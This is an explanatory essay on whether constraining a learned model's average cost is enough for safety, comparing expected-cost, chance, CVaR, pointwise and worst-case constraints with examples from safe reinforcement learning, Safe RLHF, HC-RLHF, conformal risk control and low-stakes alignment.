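# Is it enough for safety that a learned model satisfies a constraint on average?

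## What it means for a constraint to hold on average, in the tail or always

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Examples include chatbots, many robot controllers and the driving software in some cars. Developers cannot work out everything such a model will do by inspecting it, so they run it on a large sample of inputs and check whether the average of some measure of harm stays below a limit. They often train the model to meet the same limit.

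A model that passes a test may still be unsafe in use, because inputs change, rare failures add up over millions of runs, and some people look for the input that does the most damage. Researchers take four broad positions. Some think a well-chosen average is enough. Some want a limit on the worst few per cent of cases, or on each input separately. Some accept only a proof that no input in a stated set can cause a violation. Others hold that a test result means little until it forms part of an argument about the whole system around the model. Much of the disagreement is about what each kind of limit implies about the others, which is a mathematical question.

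Most of the vocabulary comes from safe reinforcement learning, which studies systems that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward while limiting some measure of damage.

### Policy, cost, limit and input distribution

Suppose a learned model drives a delivery van. The model's policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which it picks an action given what the sensors report. The cost is a number that measures how far one trip departs from what the operator allows, in this case the number of seconds the van spends above the speed limit. The operator's limit on the cost, $d$, is 25 seconds per trip. Trips are drawn from an input distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of route, weather and traffic that the van encounters.

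A trip is an example of an episode, a run of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ from start to finish, and its cost is the sum over the steps:

$$C = \sum_t c(s_t, a_t).$$

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses nearly the same cost for simulated running robots. Each time step a robot spends above a speed threshold adds one unit, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the limit on the total is 25.

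For a language model, the input is a prompt $x$ and the output is an answer $y$. A second learned model, the cost model, supplies the score $C(x,y)$ in place of a human judge. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, count an answer as safe exactly when $C(x,y) \le 0$. Under this convention, a cost can be negative, unlike the van's cost.

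The cost is a random variable because traffic is random and the policy often is too. Each constraint below restricts the cost's distribution in a different way.

### Two meanings of "soft"

Engineers call a requirement hard when they accept no violation of it. They use "soft" more loosely, for two arrangements that behave differently. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank safety in three levels (hard, probabilistic and soft) and put both arrangements in the lowest.

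One arrangement penalizes violations. The designer replaces $c \le 0$ with $c \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon \ge 0$ is the size of the overshoot, and adds a penalty to the objective that is zero only when $\epsilon$ is zero. The van may then speed whenever the time it saves is worth more than the penalty. The other arrangement limits the expected total, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c\right] \le d$. A single bad trip then incurs no penalty of its own, and good trips can offset it in the average.

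A penalty for speeding doesn't by itself limit how much the van speeds. If late parcels are penalized heavily enough, the van will speed on every trip anyway. A constraint on average speeding does limit the long-run total, but not how that total is spread across trips. The two are easy to confuse because common training methods enforce an average constraint by adjusting a penalty until the average meets the limit.

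Researchers don't use the term "soft" consistently. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, uses "soft" for limits on either the expected cost or the tail, and "hard" for safety with probability 1. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "soft" for methods that write safety into the training objective but leave the system free to try any action. It finds that most safe reinforcement learning works this way, and that the advantage is that the designer needs no explicit model of the environment.

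*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) offers a sensible rule for when a soft constraint is acceptable. Hard constraints suit cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a car collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid. Soft constraints suit training in simulation, requirements that express preferences, and violations from which the system can recover, such as a slight overshoot in speed. By that rule, a soft constraint can cover driving at 52 in a 50 zone for a few seconds, but running a red light calls for a hard constraint.

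### Five constraints and one van

The **expected-cost constraint** limits the mean over the input distribution and the policy's own randomness:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

A **chance constraint** limits how often the cost exceeds the limit, with $\delta$ as the tolerated probability:

$$P(C > d) \le \delta.$$

Equivalently, the chance constraint holds when the value at risk is at most $d$. The value at risk is a quantile of the cost, the smallest $z$ such that at least a share $1-\delta$ of episodes cost $z$ or less. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) points out that value at risk does not measure the costs above it.

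**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, fills that gap. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, and the constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\} \le d.$$

The minimum looks odd for something so simple, but it lets a computer find the quantile and the tail average in one optimisation. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced the technique for investment portfolios. (Some authors label the worst 10% by the confidence level, 0.9. Here $\alpha$ is always the size of the tail.)

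A **pointwise constraint** drops the averaging. It applies the limit to each input separately and exempts only a set of inputs with total probability zero:

$$P(C \le d) = 1.$$

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of training with constraints of this form. They object that expected-cost constraints do not determine how often violations occur or how large they get at individual points.

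A **worst-case guarantee** drops probability altogether. It is a proof that

$$C(x) \le d \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in a stated set } S,$$

however unlikely $x$ may be.

Tetteh and Fleming give an example that separates most of these. A policy has cost 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and cost 100 in the other 10, and the limit is 25. The numbers are invented, though the navigation policies that they went on to measure had heavier tails than this. Read the episodes as van trips and treat the hundred as the whole distribution:

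| Constraint | Requirement | Result for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | mean at most 25 | mean is 10: holds |
| Chance, 10% tolerated | at most 10% of trips above 25 | exactly 10%: just holds |
| Chance, 5% tolerated | at most 5% of trips above 25 | 10%: fails |
| CVaR, worst 10% | mean of the ten worst trips at most 25 | 100: fails |
| Pointwise | every trip at most 25, up to probability zero | ten trips break it: fails |
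| Worst case | every trip in the set $S$ at most 25 | fails if $S$ contains any of the ten |

The van passes on average with more than half its allowance to spare, and one trip in ten runs to four times the limit.

A chance constraint does not imply an expected-cost constraint. At the 10% level, the value at risk is 0 because 90% of trips have no speeding. If each of the ten bad trips had 10,000 seconds of speeding instead of 100, the value at risk would still be 0 and the chance constraint would still hold, but the mean would rise to 1,000 seconds and violate the expected-cost constraint. Nor does an expected-cost constraint imply a chance constraint, as the 5% row shows.

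CVaR changes gradually with the fraction of worst trips it averages over. For the worst 10% of trips it is 100. For the worst 20% it is 50, because that group includes ten clean trips as well as the ten bad ones. For the worst 40% it is 25, which just passes, and for all the trips it is the mean, 10. As the fraction shrinks toward zero, CVaR approaches the largest value that the distribution allows. The average and the pointwise constraint are therefore the two ends of one scale, and anyone who proposes a CVaR limit has to justify the fraction they choose.

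When the cost, the limit and the input distribution are fixed, some of these constraints imply others. If no trip's cost exceeds 25, the average over the worst trips cannot exceed 25 either, so the pointwise constraint implies the CVaR constraint at every fraction. The average cost of the worst 10% of trips is at least the cost at which that 10% begins, so a CVaR limit at that fraction implies the chance constraint with a tolerance of 10%. Rockafellar and Uryasev likewise noted that portfolios with low CVaR necessarily have low value at risk. The average cost of the worst trips is also at least the average cost of all trips, so a CVaR limit implies the expected-cost constraint too.

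None of these implications holds in reverse. If a van's ten worst trips include one with a cost of 160 and nine with a cost of 10, its CVaR is exactly 25, so it passes even though one trip exceeds the limit more than sixfold. Peng and colleagues note that, similarly, a language model that is safe on every prompt and answer is also safe on average, but the converse doesn't always hold.

The strength of a worst-case guarantee depends on the set $S$. If $S$ contains every input that can occur in use, the guarantee implies the pointwise constraint and every weaker one. If the proof covers only dry roads and the van also drives in rain, the guarantee doesn't apply in rain. Brunke and colleagues treat a hard constraint as a chance constraint with the probability of success set to 1, which merges the pointwise and worst-case ideas. Boero and colleagues rightly keep them separate. In robust optimisation,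 the field that designs for the worst case, someone specifies the set in advance, whereas a pointwise constraint refers to an unknown distribution that the learner sees only through samples.

In the definition of successful learning that Boero and colleagues adopt, a trained model has to satisfy the constraint with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ over new inputs, where $\epsilon$ shrinks as the sample grows. So for any finite sample, learning with a pointwise constraint guarantees only a chance constraint.

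All five definitions leave open whether the limit applies to a whole episode or to each step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, compares seven formulations that differ partly on this point and shows how to turn a limit on the total into a limit on each step. If costs are never negative, a trip stays within a limit of 25 seconds of speeding exactly when each new second of speeding fits into what remains of the 25. A per-step limit that is updated to match what remains of the total can therefore reproduce any limit on the total that must hold with probability 1.

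Satisfying constraints on average is an even weaker guarantee when there are several of them. Suppose the van also has a tailgating limit of 25 seconds per trip. Half of its trips are on motorways, where it speeds for 40 seconds and never tailgates. The other half are in town, where it tailgates for 40 seconds and never speeds. Both averages are 20 seconds, so both constraints hold on average, but no trip satisfies both. Boero and colleagues describe this possibility in general terms, as a reason to impose each requirement pointwise.

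### When an average does limit the tail

None of this makes an average uninformative. Under two conditions it restricts the bad cases quite firmly.

The simplest case is a cost that takes only the values 0 and 1. If a trip has cost 1 when the van speeds at all and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of a violation. An expected-cost constraint with a limit of 0.01 is then a chance constraint with a tolerance of 1%.

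The average score equals the probability of a bad trip only if each trip gets a single score of 0 or 1. If each second is scored 0 or 1 instead and the scores are added up over the trip, the average is the expected number of bad seconds. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) relates the two quantities with the union bound. The probability that at least one second is bad is at most the sum of the probabilities for each second, and that sum is the expected number of bad seconds. If that number is at most $\delta$, the whole trip is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$.

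The converse fails because violations cluster. The van is expected to speed for 10 seconds per trip, so the union bound says only that the probability of a bad trip is at most 10, which is uninformative. The true probability is 10%. To certify that figure from the expected count, the operator would have to reduce the average to 0.1 seconds of speeding per trip.

Many algorithms discount later steps by a constant factor per step, which loosens the relation further. With a factor of 0.99 over about a hundred steps, a guaranteed failure probability of 10% becomes about 17% under the formula that Mestres and colleagues derive. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) also replaces chance constraints with limits on cumulative cost. Meeting the new limit is necessary but not sufficient for the original safety requirement, and the remedy is to tighten the limit by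 a margin.

The other helpful condition is that costs are never negative. Markov's inequality then gives, for any level $t > 0$,

$$P(C \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{t}.$$

This is because trips with $C \ge t$ contribute at least $t \cdot P(C \ge t)$ to the mean, and the other trips can't contribute less than zero. The van's mean is 10 seconds, so at most 10% of its trips can reach 100 seconds. Exactly 10% do, so the bound is as tight as it can be.

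But if the operator knows only that the mean is within the limit of 25 seconds, up to a quarter of trips might reach 100 seconds, or up to 2.5% might reach 1,000. The inequality doesn't limit how many trips reach 25 seconds, so all of them might.

The same reasoning bounds CVaR. If no cost is negative, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trips cannot contribute more than the whole mean, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

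An operator who wants the worst 10% of trips to average at most 25 seconds of speeding can ensure this with only an expected-cost constraint, by setting its limit at 2.5 seconds. But that limit also rules out a van that speeds harmlessly for three seconds on every trip.

Neither result holds if costs can be negative. Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts and a cost limit of 0. A model's answer to one prompt has cost $-10$, and its answer to the other has cost $5$. The mean is $-2.5$, so the expected-cost constraint holds even though half the answers are unsafe. They use the term safety compensation for cases like this, where very safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average.

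*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a method for training a chatbot on separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. Ideally, every response would be safe, but this is hard to guarantee, so the method instead limits the expected cost, where cost is a measure of harm. Because cost can be negative, an extremely bland reply to a question about gardening can help offset a dangerous reply to a question about poisons and keep the average within the limit.

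Jiang and colleagues remark that assuming non-negative costs is no real restriction, because one can add a constant to the costs and to the limit. That is true of the constraint, but the constant also enters Markov's inequality. If no cost is below $-b$ and the mean is at most 0, shifting everything up by $b$ gives

$$P(C \ge t) \le \frac{b}{t+b}.$$

With $b = 10$, up to 67% of answers can have a cost score of 5 or more, and with $b = 100$, up to 95% can. If the cost model's scores have no lower limit, there is no bound on this percentage.

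Peng and colleagues fix this by replacing the cost with its positive part, $\max(C, 0)$, before averaging, so that a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. The average for the two prompts becomes $2.5$, which reveals the violation. Because negative costs can no longer offset positive ones, the average is zero only when practically every answer is safe, and Markov's inequality applies again. The constraint is still a limit on an expected cost, but the cost being averaged is now $\max(C, 0)$ instead of $C$.

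### The arithmetic of repeated use

A limit on the probability of failure per query is not a limit on the probability of failure. Let each query to a chatbot fail with probability $p$, independently of the rest. Over $n$ queries the expected number of failures is $np$, and the probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model fails on average once in a million queries, the expected number of failures in a million queries is one, and the probability of at least one is about 63%. Over ten million queries, at least one failure is nearly certain. With a billion queries a day, the model fails about a thousand times a day. To keep the probability of any failure in a million queries below 1%, the failure rate per query has to be about one in a hundred million.

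The same calculation applies to the van within a single trip. If the chance of a violation is 0.1% per second, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent seconds is also about 63%. A chance constraint therefore means little unless its author states whether it covers a step, an episode or a year of service.

Language models are tested on far fewer queries than they receive in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives typical evaluation sets as hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions per day for deployed models. If a model fails on one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has about a one in a thousand chance of finding any failure.

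Jones and colleagues also drop the assumption that all queries are alike. A language model samples its answers, so the same query can draw a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. They define a query's elicitation probability $p_i$ as the probability that this one fixed query draws the unwanted behaviour, and the risk over $n$ queries, each asked once, becomes

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

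Two models can have the same average failure rate of one in a million but pose different risks when users can repeat queries. In the first, every query has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure. In the second, one query in a million fails every time and the rest never do. If users send independent queries from the same distribution and ask each once, the average is enough to determine the risk, so both models have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million queries. But someone who finds a failure of the first model and sends the same query again will almost certainly get a harmless answer, while a query that makes the second model fail will do so every time, for that person and for anyone they tell.

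## The case for constraining the average

Developers have largely practical reasons to constrain the average failure rate, even when they know that two models with the same average can pose very different risks. They can estimate an average from a modest sample, lower it with training methods they already use, and state how much usefulness they gave up to do so. A requirement on the worst possible answer is much harder to measure or train for.

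Suppose each of a chatbot's answers gets a harm score between 0 and 1. With 10,000 randomly drawn answers, the sample average lies within 0.014 of the true average with 95% confidence, for any distribution of scores and any number of possible prompts. The sample gives no similar margin of error for the worst answer's score, because it may have missed more harmful answers.

An average is also easier to reduce in training than a maximum. Gradient methods make many small changes to a model's parameters, each in the direction that most reduces some quantity. If that quantity is the expected cost, each sampled answer gives an unbiased estimate of the direction, and averaging over a batch makes the estimate accurate enough to use. The maximum cost over all answers is harder to reduce this way, because the direction depends on a single answer that the batch probably doesn't contain.

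### Constrained Markov decision processes and the price of harm

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs $c_i$, each with its own limit $d_i$, and the problem is to find the policy that solves

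$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big] \le d_i \;\text{ for every } i,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. For the delivery van, the reward might be the value of punctual parcels and the costs might be seconds of speeding and seconds of tailgating. A chatbot is usually a simpler case with only one step: the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer.

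The Lagrangian method solves this problem by charging for cost. With total reward $R$, total cost $C$ and a single limit $d$, it replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of cost $C$ subtracts from the reward $R$. Training first holds $\lambda$ fixed and improves the policy as if $R - \lambda C$ were an ordinary reward. It then measures the average cost, raises $\lambda$ if the average exceeds the limit, and lowers it (never below zero) if the average is under the limit. The two steps alternate until $\lambda$ settles.

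In a simple example, a van averages $x$ seconds of speeding per trip, which saves time worth $100x - x^2$ pence, and the limit on the average is 25 seconds. With no charge for speeding, the operator's best choice is $x = 50$, which is 25 seconds over the limit. The charge per second of speeding is then repeatedly raised by one penny for each second of excess. At 25 pence the best choice falls to 37.5 seconds, and at 37.5 pence it falls to 31.25. The charge approaches 50 pence, where the best choice is exactly 25 seconds. At that point one more second of speeding per trip would save time worth about 50 pence, so the final charge equals the marginal cost of the limit to the operator.

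A single penalty weight on cost is enough because expected cost is linear in the policy. If a coin toss decides which of two models answers each query, the expected cost is the average of the two models' expected costs. Because of this linearity, the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal value if at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. This holds when the search covers every possible policy. A neural network can represent only some policies, and gradient methods may not find the best of those, so the method is approximate in practice.

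Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, studied how the weight on cost, $\lambda$, behaves for language models. Without changing the model's parameters, they sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost. In their theory, the expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the limit. For a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, that value was 0.6. Lower values broke the limit, and higher values met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

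This makes the trade-off between safety and usefulness open, because anyone can see the limit, how heavily violations are penalised and how much usefulness is lost. But these figures are only as reliable as the scores behind them. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same answers instead of the learned scorers, changing $\lambda$ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the grader, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. Whether a cost model measures the right thing is a separate question from whether to constrain the average, since a limit on the tail of its scores would have the same problem.

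### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* was the first to combine this procedure with a constrained Markov decision process.

The annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and they ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of the safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when they had to combine both in a single preference. A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model was trained on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with 0 as the boundary between safe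 and unsafe. The chatbot was then trained using both models, with the Lagrange multiplier on cost adjusted as the chatbot's average cost changed.

Human annotators judged that Alpaca-7B, the small chatbot used as the starting point, gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, that fell to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful. Its Elo score, a rating computed from head-to-head comparisons as in chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

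That large improvement counters the suspicion that an average constraint is too weak to change much. The constraint was only partly responsible, because before the second and third rounds researchers attacked the model and added the prompts that worked to the training set. A better test of the Lagrangian method itself compares it with training under a fixed weight on the harm penalty. The researchers tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than a weight that adjusts during training. A fixed weight has to suit both the early model, which is often harmful, and the later one, which seldom is. An adjustable weight can fall once the average is within the limit, so that training goes back to improving helpfulness.

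### A held-out test, and the option to return no model

A model's measured average cost can be just under the limit at the end of training even if its true average is over the limit. The measured average may be low by chance, or because training fit the model to the particular prompts used to measure the cost. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address both problems with a method called HC-RLHF.

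The method first divides the prompts into a training set and a test set that training never touches. It then trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to the average before comparing it with the limit. The extra margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the final test. That test runs the candidate on the held-out prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on its mean cost,

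$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of the $m$ test answers, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the confidence level. If $U$ is at most the limit, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

HC-RLHF is proven to have at most a chosen probability $\delta$, such as 10%, of returning a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples, and that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. If the cost has a known range, a developer can replace the t-test with a bound that doesn't assume normality.

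The confidence in this theorem concerns the mean, and it is easy to mistake it for confidence in individual answers. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 answers with a limit of 0, and finds a mean cost of $-0.5$ and a standard deviation of 4. The standard error is $4/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.126$, and the 95% upper bound is

$$-0.5 + 1.65 \times 0.126 \approx -0.29.$$

The model passes comfortably, but if its costs are normally distributed, about 45% of its answers have a cost above 0, which the cost model counts as unsafe. With a million answers, the upper bound would be about $-0.49$ and the developer would be even more certain that the mean is negative, but the share of unsafe answers would still be about 45%.

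Defenders of the average can reasonably reply that this developer averaged the wrong quantity. If each answer scores 1 when it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the same 1,000 answers average about 0.45, with an upper bound near 0.48, and the model fails any sensible limit. The procedure stays the same, and only the score changes. But a 0-or-1 score counts a rude remark the same as instructions for a poison, so the developer loses the original score's information about severity.

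The experiments are consistent with the theorem but are only a weak test of it. In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta$ set to 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, thirty independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time, but these trials resampled one pool of data, so they weren't fully independent. In a second experiment, with one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. HC-RLHF's caution apparently didn't make its answers less useful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated its answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

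The option to return no model is the most attractive part of the design, since most training methods return a model however bad the data are. But "No Solution Found" counts as safe in the theorem by definition. Chittepu and colleagues leave the next step to the developer, who may go back to the base model, and the procedure does not show that the base model meets the limit.

### Conformal risk control

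Conformal risk control adjusts a finished model, whereas HC-RLHF has to train a new one. It changes a single setting, $\theta$, that makes the model's output more cautious. In a program that marks tumours on medical images, raising $\theta$ could mean marking more pixels as suspicious. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose $\theta$ so that the expected loss on the next case stays below a limit, even with a small sample and no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

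The developer needs $n$ calibration examples with known correct answers and a loss that never exceeds some number $B$. The loss on each example must never rise as $\theta$ rises. Let $\hat{R}_n(\theta)$ be the average loss on the calibration examples. The rule is to pick the smallest $\theta$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}_n(\theta) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le d.$$

The left-hand side is the average loss over the $n$ calibration examples and one new case, assuming the new case has the largest possible loss. If these $n+1$ examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the new case is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss is therefore their average loss, which the rule keeps below $d$ even if the new case has the largest possible loss. If no setting satisfies the inequality, the rule chooses the most cautious one available.

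Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this to images of polyps in the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the program missed, the limit was 0.1, and there were 1,000 calibration images. With $B = 1$, the rule requires the average loss on those images to be at most 0.0991, which leaves a margin of less than 0.001 for the unseen case. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss on the remaining 781 images was 0.0987, so the method was only slightly stricter than necessary. Under some further conditions, the expected loss is at most $2B/(n+1)$ below the limit, which is about 0.002 here.

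The expectation is taken over the choice of calibration data as well as the new case, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes clear. But a hospital calibrates only once. In the polyp experiment, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0114 across splits, so if the results were roughly normal, about 45% of splits had an average loss above 0.1. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images. Still, the guarantee doesn't ensure that any particular hospital's average loss will be under the limit. HC-RLHF is stronger on this point because it bounds the probability of a bad draw.

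An average miss of 10% can also mean either that the program trims 10% from the edge of every polyp or that it finds nine out of ten polyps perfectly and misses the other entirely, a difference that would matter a great deal to a doctor.

Under this rule, very low limits also require many calibration examples. Even if the calibration examples contain no losses, the inequality requires $B/(n+1) \le d$. With $B = 1$, a limit of 10% needs at least nine examples, and a limit of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

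Recent work has removed some of the restrictions. The original rule can fail badly if the loss sometimes rises as the setting becomes more cautious. For example, if a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, raising the threshold can occasionally increase the error rate among the answers it still gives. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) covers such cases by adding a margin that depends on how much the chosen setting would change if one example were added or removed. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) relaxes the assumption of exchangeability, which often fails once a model is in use.

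Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, found a way to bring the average loss closer to the limit than the original rule does. They tested it on an image classifier that gives a set of possible labels, where a smaller set is more informative. With 50 calibration images and a limit of 15%, the original rule had an average loss of 14.21%. The new rule had an average loss of 14.95%, and its label sets were 17.2% smaller. Operating this close to the limit is sensible if the limit marks the acceptable amount of harm, but unwise if the developer was relying on the margin below it.

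One way to apply a constraint on the average to language models is to split an answer into separate claims and delete the doubtful ones, which keeps the expected number of answers with a false claim below a limit. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) objects that the remaining text is often incomplete or unhelpful. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) study models that act through software tools, for instance by sending an email. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, they point out that a limit on the whole action can hide a failure in one rare but dangerous field, such as the recipient's address, among many harmless ones. They give each type of field its own threshold and limit, so a safe message body can no longer make up for a wrong recipient, although each limit still applies to an average.

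### The objection that per-answer limits are brittle

*Safe RLHF* constrains only the average cost of responses because safety is hard to guarantee for every response. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) do the same, for the same reason, in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. This lets them prove bounds on how much reward their method loses and how far its average cost can exceed the limit.

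Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, go further and defend the average as the better target. They argue that enforcing safety on each sample would require a worst-case constraint over all responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization". They don't report an experiment on this point, but the mechanism is plausible. If only the worst answer counts, each training step depends on the worst answer in the latest batch, and the next batch may push the model in a different direction. A harmless answer that the cost model wrongly scores as harmful can then dominate training, but it would hardly affect an average over thousands of answers.

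Their own method drops the moving price and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\; 0\big)$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. The penalty is zero while the average is within the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the most that a policy can gain by breaking the limit is $R_{\max}$, so a price of $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the excess at the optimum below $\epsilon$. In their experiments Pandit and colleagues use a moderate price without calculating $R_{\max}$, so the proof doesn't directly cover the models they trained.

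Their constraint is also on an expectation, which is in some tension with their own arguments. They criticise Lagrangian methods for satisfying the constraint only on average over training, and they describe guarantees for each instance as essential against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Their constraint does have one advantage over Safe RLHF's. Their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, which limits how far very safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) also criticises expected-cost constraints for allowing this offsetting.

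The brittleness argument is strongest against a maximum over all possible answers. It is weaker against intermediate requirements such as the rectified cost of Peng and colleagues, which is still an average that gradient methods can handle. Boero and colleagues also dispute the claim that pointwise constraints are too hard to learn.

### When no single decision matters much

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) gives a reason why constraining a model's average behaviour might be enough. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend), calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, what matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

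In such a situation, the developer doesn't have to foresee difficult inputs. When the inputs change, the system may behave badly until the developer retrains it on the new cases, but the total damage is small because each decision matters little. Retraining thus addresses the main weakness of a measured average, which is that it describes only the inputs in the sample.

The formal version compares the system with an aligned one. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves like the aligned system from then on. The total loss from using the real system then equals the sum of its one-step shortfalls,

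$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big],$$

where $y_t$ is its output and $y_t^*$ is the aligned system's. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can matter and $k$ the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss within a constant multiple of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

Suppose one decision can do at most £10 of damage, retraining takes effect after 1,000 decisions, and the constant is 1. Over 100 million decisions, the bound on total damage is £100 million, or £1 per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, it is £1 billion, or 10 pence per decision. As the number of decisions increases further, the bound on the total keeps growing, but the average per decision approaches zero.

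Gradient descent provably achieves a bound of this kind for convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano argues informally that any shortfall from the optimum should limit aligned and unaligned systems alike. He also assumes a good measure of each output's value, which he regards as the main unsolved difficulty. He proposed the low-stakes case as a cleaner part of the alignment problem to work on first, not as a description of the world, and left catastrophes to be treated separately.

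Irreversible failures are the most serious difficulty in applying the argument to a real system. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with such guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable. If only the average loss has to approach zero, the system may make any number of mistakes. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. Suppose a system runs for $T$ steps with a chance of catastrophe of $1/\sqrt{T}$ at each. The average risk approaches zero as $T$ grows, but over a million steps the risk is one in a thousand at each step, and the chance of getting through them all is practically zero.

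Correlated failures cause a different problem. Suppose a thousand vans run the same software and each fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one van breaks down each day and a small repair crew can cope. If they have a common cause, such as the first snow of winter, all thousand vans may fail together on one day in a thousand, which is still an average of one failure per day.

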